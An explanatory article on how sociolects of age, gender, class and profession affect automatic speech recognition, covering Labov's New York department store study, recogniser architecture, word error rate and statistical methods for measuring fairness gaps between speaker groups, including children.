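# Sociolects and speech models: how age, gender, class and profession affect recognition, and what can be done without new recordings

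## What is a sociolect, and how does a machine turn speech into text?

A sociolect is the way of speaking typical of a social group, such as an age group, a class or a profession. A speech recogniser is a computer system that turns recorded speech into text, a task called automatic speech recognition (ASR). People use recognisers for captions and dictation, and hospitals, police forces and probation services have begun to use them for transcripts. Recognisers make more mistakes with some sociolects than with others, partly because of how people speak and partly because of how the systems work.

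### Sociolect, dialect, register and style

The sociolinguist Peter Trudgill associates a sociolect with its speakers' social background and a regional dialect with where they come from. Whether an American calls a soft drink "pop" or "coke" depends largely on region. Saying "he here" for "he's here" is a social pattern, because speakers of African American English do so in every part of the United States. Regional and social variation often overlap. Newcastle English is a regional dialect of north-east England, but working-class speakers in the city drop the h at the start of a word while others usually keep it, according to *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* (Serditova and Tang, 2026). Sociolects and regional dialects both contrast with the standard variety, the form of a language used as the norm in schools, broadcasting and most training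 data.

Register is the way a person's speech varies with the occasion. Linguists adopted the term in the 1960s to separate variation that depends on the use from variation that depends on the speaker. A lawyer, for example, speaks legalese in court but not at dinner. Professional speech can be a register, part of a sociolect, or both. A surgeon's vocabulary is a register during an operation, and it becomes part of a sociolect once surgeons talk that way among themselves and outsiders can identify them by it. Style is the mix of features that one person puts together. Robert Podesva studied a gay lawyer who combined features common in professional speech with others common in gay men's speech. Scholars define these terms differently, and some treat sociolect and register as the same thing.

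### The department store study

To show that a pronunciation follows social rank, a linguist has to count how often speakers use it. In *The Social Stratification of (r) in New York City Department Stores*, Labov (1972) described how, in November 1962, he did this for the r after a vowel, in words such as "car" and "fourth". According to Linguistics Research Digest's *Revisiting New York department stores* (2013), New Yorkers still did not pronounce this r in the 1890s. By 1962 they sometimes did.

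Labov looked for a fine difference within a single occupation, because comparing lawyers with janitors would have been too easy a test. He chose the staff of three Manhattan stores: Saks Fifth Avenue at the top of the price and fashion scale, Macy's in the middle and S. Klein at the bottom. That October the stores advertised women's coats at $90, $79.95 and $23 respectively. Wages did not follow the same order (Saks seems to have paid less than Macy's), so the jobs differed in rank mainly because of prestige and working conditions.

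Labov posed as a customer and asked employees the way to a department that he knew was on the fourth floor. When an employee answered "Fourth floor", he leaned forward and said "Excuse me?", and the employee usually repeated it more carefully. Then he walked out of sight and wrote down which r's he had heard. He collected answers from 264 people in about six and a half hours. Of the 68 people at Saks, 62% pronounced some or all of their r's, compared with 51% of the 125 at Macy's and 20% of the 71 at Klein's.

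The stores also differed in the race and jobs of their staff, so Labov repeated the count for white saleswomen native to New York alone. The stores kept the same order, with somewhat smaller differences. Even within Saks, 74% of staff on the spacious upper floors used some or all r's, against 46% on the crowded ground floor. An obvious weakness of the method is that Labov made no tape, judged each r by ear and knew what result he expected. But his tape-recorded interviews with a random sample of Lower East Side residents showed the same pattern by class and age, which makes the finding credible.

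### Age, generation and situation

Young and old people can speak differently for two reasons. The language may be changing, with each generation keeping the habits of its youth. Or the feature may be age-graded, meaning that individuals change as they grow older while the community stays the same. The linguist J. K. Chambers describes age-grading in southern Ontario, where children learn to call the last letter of the alphabet "zee" from a rhyming song and later switch to the Canadian "zed". In Toronto in 1979, two-thirds of twelve-year-olds said "zee", compared with only 8% of adults. By 1991, when those children were about twenty-five, the share in their age group had fallen to 39%. Judged by the 1979 survey alone, "zee" would have seemed to be replacing "zed".

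People tend to use standard forms most between the ages of about 30 and 55, when the pressure of working life is strongest. Teenagers, and to some extent retired people, use fewer of them.

The New York r was a real change, but it did not spread evenly. At Saks younger staff used more r than older staff, at Macy's older staff used more, and at Klein's age made no clear difference. Labov argues that young people of high status took up the new prestige form early, while lower-middle-class speakers adopted it in middle age, having grown up when New York schools still taught the r-less form as correct. This distinction matters when training a recogniser, because old recordings of teenagers remain useful for features that every generation of teenagers repeats but go out of date for features that are changing.

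People also change their pronunciation with the situation. In the word "floor", Macy's staff pronounced the r in 44% of first answers and 61% of repeated ones. The figure rose from 8% to 18% at Klein's and from 63% to 64% at Saks. In "fourth" the overall change was negligible, and Labov thought a request to repeat was a weak way to make people speak carefully. He later stated as a principle that there are no single-style speakers. Some linguists explain the shifts by how much attention people pay to their speech, others by whom they are addressing or how they want to appear.

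People speak more formally in an interview than among friends because they know somebody is listening. Recordings of people reading aloud are even less like everyday talk. Training data may therefore include a speaker but not the way they ordinarily talk.

### Where sociolects differ

Sociolects differ at every level of speech, most noticeably in their vowels. In Newcastle, for example, older working-class speakers may end the vowel of "face" in a neutral "uh", while speakers of southern standard English glide towards "ee".

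Many speakers shorten a group of consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes'". In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) studied this habit in 223 African American speakers. The shortening also occurs in other varieties of English, at different rates, and is more common before a consonant than before a vowel.

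The same work covers a point of grammar, the missing "is" or "are" in sentences like "She happy". The omission follows a rule and is not a mistake. Speakers of African American English leave the verb out only in the present tense, and only where other Americans could contract it, as in "She's happy".

Vocabulary can mark fine distinctions of social rank. The anthropologist Asif Agha reports that among Tamil speakers in India, the Mudaliyar use *sooru* as their ordinary word for food, while the Iyengar, a Brahmin group, say *saado* and use *sooru* as a disparaging term.

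Prosody (the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech) also varies. Serditova and Tang cite Lai and Holliday, who found that recognisers make more errors with African American speakers whose vowels vary more in length.

### From sound to text

Older recognisers had three separate parts. One matched audio to speech sounds, another matched speech sounds to spellings, and a third estimated which word sequences were likely. Most current systems do all of this in one neural network. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses Whisper, a freely available recogniser from OpenAI, as a main example.

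A microphone converts the changing air pressure of a voice into a waveform, which the computer stores as a list of numbers, typically 16,000 for each second. Every 10 milliseconds, software measures how much energy a 25-millisecond window of the waveform contains in each of 128 frequency bands. The result is a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one side and frequency along the other. Vowels appear as bands of strong energy at the resonances of the vocal tract, which differ between children and adults. Whisper works on 30 seconds at a time, or 3,000 columns of the picture, and its first layers merge neighbouring columns to leave 1,500.

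The encoder turns each of these columns into a long list of numbers that represents the sound in its context. It uses the whole 30 seconds, both before and after the sound, so the surrounding sounds can help identify a half-swallowed vowel.

The decoder writes the words. It works from left to right and produces one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the encoder's output and the text so far. If X is the sound and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens, the probability of the whole transcript is a product:

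p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

Every factor after the first depends on the earlier words as well as on the sound. The decoder therefore learns during training which words usually follow others, and for that reason Jurafsky and Martin call it a conditional language model. This helps greatly when the sound is unclear, but it can also override what a person said. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*, give the example of a speaker from northern England or the Midlands who said "I were like, just messing about". The recogniser wrote "I don't like just messing about". They think the likely reason is that such systems favour a predictable, grammatical sentence over one that matches the sounds.

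Engineers can strengthen the effect by adding a separate language model that has learned from text alone. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, give the usual formula, in which a weight α sets the influence of the text model:

score(y) = log P(y | X) + α log P_text(y)

As an invented example, suppose a Newcastle speaker says "me life". From the sound alone, the recogniser gives "me life" a probability of 0.6 and "my life" 0.4, so it would choose correctly. But the text model rates "my life" as 50 times likelier. With α at 0.3, this multiplies the odds for "my life" by 50 to the power 0.3, or about 3.2. The odds are now roughly two to one in favour of "my life", so the recogniser chooses the standard form.

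Some recognisers have no decoder of this kind. In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network predicts a letter or a blank for each slice of sound without regard to the letters it has already predicted, so it captures little about which word sequences are likely unless engineers add a text model. Mojarad and Tang compared five models of several designs and found that dropped consonants mainly caused errors in the word where they occurred, while a missing "is" or "are" did more to raise the error rate of the whole utterance.

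### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Training usually has two stages. In the first, pretraining, a network learns from a very large collection of speech, which does not always need transcripts. For wav2vec 2.0, engineers hid parts of the sound and trained the network to pick out the missing piece from a set of alternatives. Tabrej and colleagues report that after pretraining on 53,000 hours of speech, the network needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to become competitive at recognising audiobooks. OpenAI instead trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, together with whatever transcripts came with it, accurate or not.

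Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen collection, such as children's speech or the speech of one city. It starts from what the network has already learned, so it can work with little material. *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Encoder Capability Challenge for Large Audio Language Models* (2026), a competition between encoders on a range of listening tasks, found that pretrained encoders did far better than those trained from scratch, and that the best had been trained alongside a large language model that served as the decoder.

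### Counting the errors

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A person writes a reference transcript of what the speaker said, and a program lines it up with the recogniser's text. The program counts the words that the recogniser replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I), and divides by the number of words in the reference, N:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

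For languages such as Chinese, researchers count characters instead and speak of the character error rate (CER).

Serditova and Tang found that a commercial recogniser changed "me life" to "my life" and "telly" to "television". If a speaker said "me life on the telly", these changes would produce "my life on the television". The meaning survives, but two of the five words have been substituted, so the WER is 40%. A transcript with a lower WER can still change the meaning. Harrington and colleagues compare the sentence "I was at home" with three faulty versions: "He was at home", "I was home" and "I was not at home". Each has one error relative to the four words of the original, a WER of 25%, but in a police interview only "I was home" would be harmless.

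Harmless rewriting seems to be the exception. Such standardisations made up 9.8% of the 3,005 dialect-related errors that Serditova and Tang classified. Harrington and colleagues ran a variant of Whisper on five-minute recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. They judged that 88.5% of the substitutions lost the original meaning, though they concede that such judgements are partly subjective. About a quarter of the substitutions changed the meaning but still made sense and sounded like the original, which makes them hard to catch when checking the transcript.

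Averages have improved a great deal. The best systems of 2005 got 20–30% of words wrong. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking that covered 86 models and 12 datasets by March 2026, now has a leader at about 4.4%, according to Harrington and colleagues. But an average depends on what goes into it. Jurafsky and Martin list these rough error rates for good systems of 2023–24:

| Kind of American English speech | WER |
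|---|---|
| Audiobooks, "clean" part | 1.4% |
| Audiobooks, "other" part | 2.6% |
| Telephone calls between strangers | 5.8% |
| Telephone calls between family members | 11% |
| Interviews with speakers of African American English | 16.2% |
| Dinner parties, distant microphones | 25.5% |

The rows differ in noise, topic and formality as well as in speakers, so they cannot isolate the effect of a sociolect. But the split between "clean" and "other" audiobooks in the LibriSpeech collection is based on the speakers. An existing recogniser was run over all the readers, and those with the lower error rates, whose accents are closer to US English, went into the "clean" half. A very low error rate on that half partly reflects the choice of speakers who were already easy to recognise automatically.

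### Distribution shift and overfitting

Distribution shift is a difference between the speech a model was trained on and the speech it is used to transcribe. For example, a shift occurs when a recogniser trained on adults reading novels is used to transcribe a child telling a story or a Newcastle pensioner ringing a call centre. Jurafsky and Martin give the general rule that speech is easier to recognise when the speaker uses the variety the system was trained on.

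Overfitting means learning patterns that hold in the training data but fail on new speech. In the extreme case, a model memorises its recordings. The standard check is to keep some recordings out of training. If the model does well on the speech it trained on and badly on the rest, it has overfitted. Whisper's developers wrote that "over-fitting is not a large concern" for their first models, because training had passed over the very large collection of recordings only two or three times.

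The recordings that engineers keep back to check a model normally come from the same collection as the training recordings, with the same mix of speakers. Training reduces the average error over that mix, so a sociolect found in only one recording in a thousand has little weight in either the training or the check. A model can therefore pass the check even if it recognises that sociolect badly.

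## How can a gap between groups of speakers be measured?

The usual method is to calculate the word error rate separately for each speaker group, such as women or people under 30, and compare the rates. Studies using this method often reach opposite conclusions. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) lists some in which recognisers do worse with women, some in which they do better, and some in which the result depends on the subgroup. Most studies report more errors for non-native speakers, but one reports fewer. Findings on older adults vary widely.

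Some of the disagreement may come from testing different recognisers. Herron and colleagues attribute more of it to method, because studies that test several recognisers mostly find that the recognisers fail the same groups. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021) show how easily method can produce a contradiction in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*. They trained a recogniser on the LibriSpeech audiobooks and tested it separately on the "clean" and the "other" readers. Men had an error rate 14% lower than women's among the "clean" readers and 34% higher among the "other" readers, and both differences were statistically significant by the usual calculation. But one test had only 40 readers and the other 33, and neither difference was significant once Liu and colleagues allowed for differences between individual readers.

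### Averaging by utterance or by speaker

The simplest average gives every utterance the same weight. For a group g with U utterances:

WER by utterance (g) = (1 / U) × Σ WER of each utterance

The alternative is to average each person's utterances first and then average the S speakers:

WER by speaker (g) = (1 / S) × Σ average WER of each speaker

In an invented group of three people, Ann records 80 commands, and Ben and Cara record 10 each. The recogniser has a WER of 40% on each of Ann's commands and 10% on each of the others'. Averaged over utterances, the group's WER is (80 × 40% + 20 × 10%) / 100 = 34%. Averaged over speakers, it is (40% + 10% + 10%) / 3 = 20%. If another group has a WER of 20% by either method, the gap between the groups is 14 percentage points when averaged over utterances and zero when averaged over speakers.

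Herron and colleagues recommend averaging error rates by speaker, because even eighty recordings of one person are weak evidence about that person's group. Many researchers instead pool all the errors in a group and divide by all the words, which also gives more weight to whoever talks most. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) compares ways to fine-tune a recogniser for six people with dysarthria, a disorder that slurs speech. One way was significantly better than another when errors were pooled, but the difference was not statistically significant when speakers were weighted equally. Five of the six people did better with it and the sixth did worse, but that person contributed little text, so the worse result had little effect on the pooled figure.

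### Differences, ratios and extremes

Herron and colleagues give the two formulas most often used to turn group averages into a measure of unfairness. A group's relative error compares it with everyone in the data:

relative error (g) = 100 × (WER of g − WER of all) / WER of all

The WER gap for a variable such as age is the highest relative error among its groups minus the lowest. A group's relative error is the percentage by which its WER differs from the overall WER. If the overall WER is 16% and two groups have WERs of 20% and 12%, their relative errors are +25% and −25%, and the gap is 50 percentage points.

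A gap can also be expressed as a percentage of one group's error rate, but papers differ on which group's rate they use. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports error rates of 13.3% for men and 5.2% for women with the small version of Whisper. It divides the difference by the higher rate and gets a gap of 61%. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) divides by the lower rate, which would make the same gap 156%.

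The choice of comparison group can reverse a conclusion. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a Dutch recogniser on adult native speakers and tested it on children, teenagers, older adults and non-native speakers. They then trained it again with altered copies of the recordings, some speeded up or slowed down and some with parts of the spectrogram blanked out. On speech addressed to a machine, every group's error rate fell. The average gap relative to the best of these groups rose from 13.2 to 18.7 points, because native teenagers had gained most, but the average gap relative to ordinary adult speakers fell from 25.5 to 21.5.

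A ratio can also make a bad recogniser look fair. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers. An older wav2vec 2.0 model had the smallest ratio between the highest and lowest error rates across ethnic groups, at 1.58, but its error rate for Black speakers was 41.6%. A newer model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a ratio of 3.03 but an error rate of only 8.5% for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues therefore advise reporting each group's error rate alongside any ratio.

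Any measure based on the best and worst groups has a further flaw, which Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, demonstrate by proof and simulation. Chance pushes some groups up and others down, so the measured spread is on average larger than the true one. For the variance between K groups, the excess is exactly the average of the groups' squared standard errors:

expected measured variance = true variance + (1 / K) × Σ (standard error of each group)²

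Suppose a system is right 80% of the time for everyone, and a researcher divides 5,000 people into 100 groups of 50. Each group's score has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the best and worst groups will typically be more than 25 points apart by chance. Lum and colleagues correct the variance between group scores by subtracting the amount that chance is expected to add.

This matters when comparing a variable with many groups to one with few. Ginjala and colleagues report that Whisper-small's error rate varied 15-fold across 21 first languages, from 1.0% for Filipino to 14.3% for French. They included any language with at least 50 utterances, but the average speaker in the collection they used recorded about 45, so a group could consist of one or two people.

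### Comparing like with like

A confounder is another factor that differs between the groups and affects recognition. Herron and colleagues imagine a test in which one man in 20 has Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder to recognise, but only one woman in 100 does. Part of the men's higher error rate would be due to the disease, but anyone who did not know about it would attribute the whole gap to gender.

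Recording quality is a common confounder. If poorer speakers own worse microphones or live in noisier homes, their error rates will be higher even if their speech is no harder to recognise. Removing noisy recordings isolates the effect of the speech itself, but the measured gap then excludes part of the disadvantage these speakers face when they use the system.

The difficulty of the text raises the same choice. Researchers should give everyone the same sentences to test how well a recogniser handles a group's pronunciation, but let speakers choose their own words to test how well it works for them in daily life, since vocabulary and grammar are part of a sociolect. The two designs are easy to confuse. Ginjala and colleagues say that the speakers in Fair-speech, a collection Meta made for testing recognisers, all read the same sentences, and conclude that any gaps must come from the sound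 or the model. But according to Veliche and colleagues, who made the collection, the speakers answered prompts in their own words.

Social variables also overlap. Researchers can account for this by comparing only people who match on every other recorded variable, for example men and women of the same age, ethnicity, income and first language. They repeat this conditional comparison for each combination and average the results.

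Some differences exist only in particular combinations of variables. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the term intersectionality for the discrimination that people face when they belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. In recognition research, an intersectional group, such as older women who are not native speakers, is defined by several variables together. Herron and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which the gap between speakers from Flanders and the Netherlands was largest among children and teenagers and smallest among older adults, a pattern that a single regional average would have hidden.

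### The Fair-speech case

Fair-speech contains about 56 hours of voice commands from 593 paid speakers in the United States, who reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, first language and income. Herron and colleagues tested three recognisers on it: Whisper-medium, a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on audiobooks, and a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on volunteers' recordings. Their unadjusted results agreed with those of Veliche and colleagues, who give these error rates for a smaller and a larger Whisper:

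| Group | Speakers | Whisper-small | Whisper-large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–22 | 84 | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Aged 23–30 | 95 | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Aged 31–45 | 285 | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Aged 46–65 | 129 | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| Women | 321 | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| Men | 272 | 13.3% | 7.9% |
| Income up to $50,000 | 335 | 7.7% | 5.4% |
| Income $50,000–100,000 | 217 | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| Income above $100,000 | 41 | 5.6% | 3.6% |
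| Black | 180 | 17.0% | 9.5% |
| White | 124 | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Several of these gaps look odd. Voices change little in middle age, so there is no obvious reason for speakers aged 31–45 to have more errors than the next younger and older groups. Men's error rate is about twice women's, a much larger difference than other studies have found. Native speakers of English also had more errors than non-native speakers.

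Herron and colleagues removed recordings with loud background noise, along with speakers and utterances whose error rates were more than three standard deviations from the mean. They also counted the words missing from a standard English dictionary and found little difference between groups. When they then compared only people who matched on all the other variables, the age gap and the overall gap between men and women disappeared. Income had no consistent effect. Only ethnicity still made a significant difference, with more errors than average for Black speakers and fewer for White speakers. The collection has many more recordings of Black men than of Black women, which probably explains part of the raw gender gap.

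Ethnicity also explained the strange result on first language. When Herron and colleagues divided the native speakers by ethnicity, only Black native speakers had worse results than other groups, and this was true for all three recognisers.

The null results on age, gender and income are much weaker evidence than the positive result on ethnicity. Even without counting first language, two genders, four age groups, three income bands and seven ethnicities make 168 combinations, with an average of 3.5 speakers each. Women did much worse than men in some matched groups and much better in others, so real differences may cancel out in the average. Removing extreme speakers could also hide part of a gap if the recogniser fails badly more often in one group. The published data includes nobody under 18 or over 65, so the result on age does not apply to children or old people.

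Searching combinations of speaker traits for the worst-scoring group can mislead, because with so many tiny groups, some will have terrible scores by chance. For Whisper, the worst-scoring group was a subset of Native Hawaiians, although Native Hawaiians as a whole did much better than Black speakers.

How a team runs the test can matter as much as how it groups the speakers. Ginjala and colleagues also ran Whisper-small on Fair-speech and got an error rate of 12.8% for people aged 46–65, compared with 5.1% in the table. They conclude that Whisper is weak with this age group and Qwen3-ASR is strong. Since the table shows a lower error rate for the same model, the weakness may come from their settings or from how they tidied the text before scoring.

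### How many speakers are enough?

The number of speakers needed in each group depends on the gap to be detected, δ, and on how much individual speakers differ within a group, measured by the standard deviation σ:

n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

The two z values set the risk of error. For a two-sided test at 95% confidence, which looks for a gap in either direction, z_α is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, z_β is 0.84. Herron and colleagues take a gap of 0.10, or 10 percentage points, and a standard deviation of 0.15 as reasonable values for Fair-speech:

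n > 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.10² ≈ 35

They describe the test as one-sided, meaning it checks for a gap in one direction only. In that case z_α is 1.645 and about 28 speakers would be enough.

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of speakers needed, so detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 141 speakers per group and detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 880. More recordings of the same people help only a little, because they make each person's score more precise but do not reduce the real differences between people.

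Assuming the same standard deviation, the difference between Fair-speech's 41 high earners and 335 low earners has a 95% margin of error of nearly 5 points either way. The raw difference with the larger Whisper model was 1.8 points, which is within that margin. A test on these speakers could rule out a very large income gap, but it could not show that there was no gap.

Showing that two groups are equal takes a different test. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), an evaluation of a system that detects AI-generated speech, sets a margin of 2 points in advance and counts two groups as equivalent only if the whole 99% confidence interval for their difference lies inside it. With the same margin, a recogniser test with a standard deviation of 15 points across speakers would need over 430 speakers per group to show equivalence, even at 95% confidence and with a measured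 difference of zero.

### Mixed-effects models and ASR-FAIRBENCH

Dividing speakers into matched groups soon leaves too few in each. Liu and colleagues instead proposed a regression that can take several variables into account while using everyone's recordings. For utterance j by speaker i, it treats the number of word errors, C, as a random count with an average of λ:

C_ij ~ Poisson(λ_ij)

log λ_ij = log N_ij + μ_group(i) + r_i + θ · x_ij

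N is the number of words spoken, so the expected number of errors grows in proportion to length. μ is the effect of the speaker's group, and x contains other variables such as age, with weights θ. r_i adjusts for the individual speaker and is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The model is called "mixed-effects" because it combines fixed effects for groups with random effects for people. If μ is 0.33 higher for men than for women, men's error rate is e^0.33, or 1.39, times women's.

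Liu and colleagues tested the regression on artificial data with no real difference between the two groups, where a sound test should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. In one experiment, a confounder that raised errors by about 11% affected 90% of one group's utterances and 10% of the other's. The ordinary comparison raised a false alarm 83.3% of the time and the regression 5.1%. In another experiment, each group had 100 speakers who differed considerably from one another. The ordinary comparison, which treated their utterances as independent, raised a false alarm 42.6% of the time and the regression 5.2%.

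The regression adjusts only for the variables researchers include. Veliche and colleagues used it on Fair-speech with one of Meta's own recognisers and found that men's error rate was 1.39 times women's (95% interval 1.26 to 1.53). But they included only gender and the individual speaker, so the figure may still reflect the larger number of Black men and does not contradict the matched comparison. Unless researchers add terms for combinations of variables, the regression also assumes that gender multiplies errors by the same factor in every ethnic group.

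Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues (2025), in *ASR-FAIRBENCH*, built a public ranking on this model. They run each recogniser on a tenth of Fair-speech, 2,648 utterances, and use the regression to predict an error rate for each group. They rescale these rates so that the best group scores 100 and the worst 0, then average them according to the size of the groups. If a variable makes a statistically significant difference, with a p-value below 0.05, they multiply its score by p / 0.05. The average over all variables is the overall fairness score, which they combine with accuracy:

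FAAS = 10 × log₁₀(overall fairness score / WER)

A serious drawback of the rescaling is that it discards the size of the gap. With two groups of equal size, one scores 100 and the other 0, so the average is 50 whether they are a tenth of a point apart or thirty points. The size of the gap affects the fairness score only through the p-value, which also depends on the number of recordings. In the published ranking, Whisper-tiny had a higher fairness score than Whisper-medium (64.8 against 56.6), although its error rate was four times as high (24% against 6%). Whisper-medium still had the higher combined score (29.4 against 24.3) because it was more accurate.

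*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, concludes that no single number can capture fairness, because some reasonable definitions of it conflict. A comparison of sociolects is more informative if it gives each group's error rate, averaged across speakers, with the number of speakers and a margin of error, instead of a combined score.

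### Is word error rate the right measure?

These methods usually start from WER. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, counted 305 papers on speech recognition at the Interspeech conferences of 2023 to 2025. Of these, 86.6% used WER, and 180 papers used no other metric.

WER gives a trivial error the same weight as a serious one, so Cheng and colleagues compared it with measures that take meaning into account. WER was the same when a recogniser changed "the store" to "this store" as when it changed "plastic snake" to "plastic snack", but one of the other measures, EmbER, was ten times as high for the second error.

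Cheng and colleagues also ran four recognisers on five collections and tested how well the speaker's traits, the recording conditions, the collection and the recogniser together predicted each measure. These factors explained 29% of the variation in EmbER but only 4% of the variation in WER. They infer that WER hides differences between speakers. The result suggests that WER is a noisy measure for single utterances, but part of the 29% comes from differences between collections and recognisers. A measure of meaning also relies on another language model, which may itself work less well on non-standard speech.

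The measurement also depends on the reference transcript. If the transcriber writes "my life" for a Newcastle speaker's "me life", a recogniser that standardises the phrase is scored as correct. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* that many transcripts record what the speaker supposedly meant to say and leave out repetitions and hesitations. People who stutter have asked for more control over whether transcripts include these, while people with aphasia, a language disorder, have said they prefer the cleanest transcript.

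The transcripts in Fair-speech keep colloquial and repeated words as spoken. An expert who checked 200 of them still found an error rate of 1.47%, which matters when the recogniser's error rate is 3% or 4%.

Few critics want to abandon WER, which is easy to calculate and allows comparison with earlier work. Teleki and colleagues propose adding measures suited to how a recogniser is used, such as how often it invents harmful text, and asking the people affected which errors matter to them.

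## How well are children and older people recognised?

Recognisers make many more errors with young children than with adults. They transcribe healthy people in their sixties who are reading aloud about as accurately as younger adults, but error rates seem to rise after 85 and are much higher for people with dementia.

### Why children's voices are different

A simple model of the vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips, is a tube closed at one end. Such a tube resonates at the frequencies for which its length is one quarter, three quarters or five quarters of a wavelength, and so on. If L is the length and c the speed of sound, about 350 metres per second in warm, moist air, the nth resonance is:

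f_n = (2n − 1) × c / (4 × L)

An adult man's vocal tract is about 17.5 cm long and resonates near 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz when he says a neutral "uh". A young child's 12 cm tract resonates near 729, 2,188 and 3,646 Hz, about 46% higher. The tongue and lips move these resonances to make other vowels, and listeners identify a vowel mainly by the resonances' frequencies. A child's resonances therefore appear in different bands of the spectrogram from those a recogniser has learned to associate with each vowel in adults. A traditional telephone line, which carries nothing above 4,000 Hz, keeps four of the man's resonances but only three of the child's.

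Children's voices are also higher in pitch. A man's vocal folds vibrate roughly 120 times a second and a young child's roughly 300 times. A vowel's energy is concentrated at multiples of this rate, which for the child are 300, 600, 900 Hz and so on. A resonance at 729 Hz falls between two of these multiples, so the spectrogram shows its position less precisely than it would for a deeper voice.

Conversely, a system trained on children's speech can fail on adults. *PEDBench* (2026), a test of how well speech models detect pronunciation errors, included BabAR, a system built to transcribe the speech sounds of young children. BabAR returned nothing for 42% of 1,188 recordings of adults. When the researchers raised the pitch of 80 of the failed recordings by seven semitones, a factor of about 1.5, BabAR produced a transcript for 92% of them.

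Young children have less control over their tongue and lips than adults, and may pronounce a word differently each time. They hesitate and start again, and they use forms such as "goed" where a decoder trained on adults gives a higher probability to "went". They also make mistakes when reading aloud. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of Dutch children aged 7 to 11, who misread 53.5% of the items, mostly short sentences. In one example, a child read *schrapen* ("scrape") as *schrappen* ("delete"), but the recogniser transcribed it as *schrapen*. A reading tutor that relied on this transcript would miss the mistake.

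### Error rates for children

*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recognisers on WildASR, a benchmark released in March 2026. It has separate tests for recording conditions, types of speaker and difficult utterances, such as very short ones, so a poor score can be traced to a particular cause. All the recordings are of real people, partly because synthetic child voices proved far too easy to recognise.

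The tests by age cover English and Chinese, with 300 English and 1,000 Chinese clips for each age group. Tay and colleagues removed noisy recordings and checked the transcripts by hand. The table gives word error rates for English and character error rates for Chinese:

| Recogniser | Children, English | Children, Chinese | Older adults, English | Older adults, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.2% | 55.3% | 0.7% | 41.4% |
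| Whisper large-v3 | 21.7% | 52.0% | 0.2% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.1% | 58.6% | 1.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26.7% | 23.4% | 1.5% | 18.6% |
| Nova 2 | 27.4% | 54.4% | 2.9% | 51.6% |
| Scribe V1 | 29.3% | 65.1% | 0.8% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 29.4% | 39.9% | 1.1% | 36.0% |

The size of the gap for children depends on which recordings their speech is compared with. The same seven systems had average error rates of 4.1% in English and 7.8% in Chinese on clean recordings of people reading sentences aloud, and 19.9% and 14.6% on conversations. For the English-speaking children, whose recordings come from sources with both free speech and set sentences, the average was 25.4%, about six times the rate for reading but only about a quarter higher than the rate for conversation. The Chinese children, aged 3 to 5, averaged 49.8%, more than three times the rate for conversation.

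Some of the Chinese figures are unstable. Tay and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with ten wordings of the instruction to transcribe. Its error rate on the Chinese children had a standard deviation of 46.1 points, compared with at most 0.6 points for any group in English.

Later tests of other models still show a gap. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Tencent's recogniser had an error rate of 6.25% on a test set of children and older adults, about twice its 3.18% on Chinese speech from business use. The report combines the two age groups, so the figure could hide a much higher rate for one of them. *KIRA* (2026), a paper on a reading test for children, compares seven recognisers on English recordings of American schoolchildren talking to a science tutor. Error rates ranged from 13.9% to 38.1%, and further training on such recordings reduced the lowest rate to 8.8%.

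These tests lack a matched group of adults. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) includes one, using speech recorded inside an MRI scanner. The recogniser Qwen3 had an error rate of 33.3% for the children and 8.3% for the adults, but there were only three adults.

Results are worst for the youngest children. The review *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports that the best of several older recognisers got 57.8% of words wrong in preschool classrooms with children aged 3 to 5. In home recordings of two toddlers, another system got 60% of speech sounds wrong.

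### The Arabic classroom recordings

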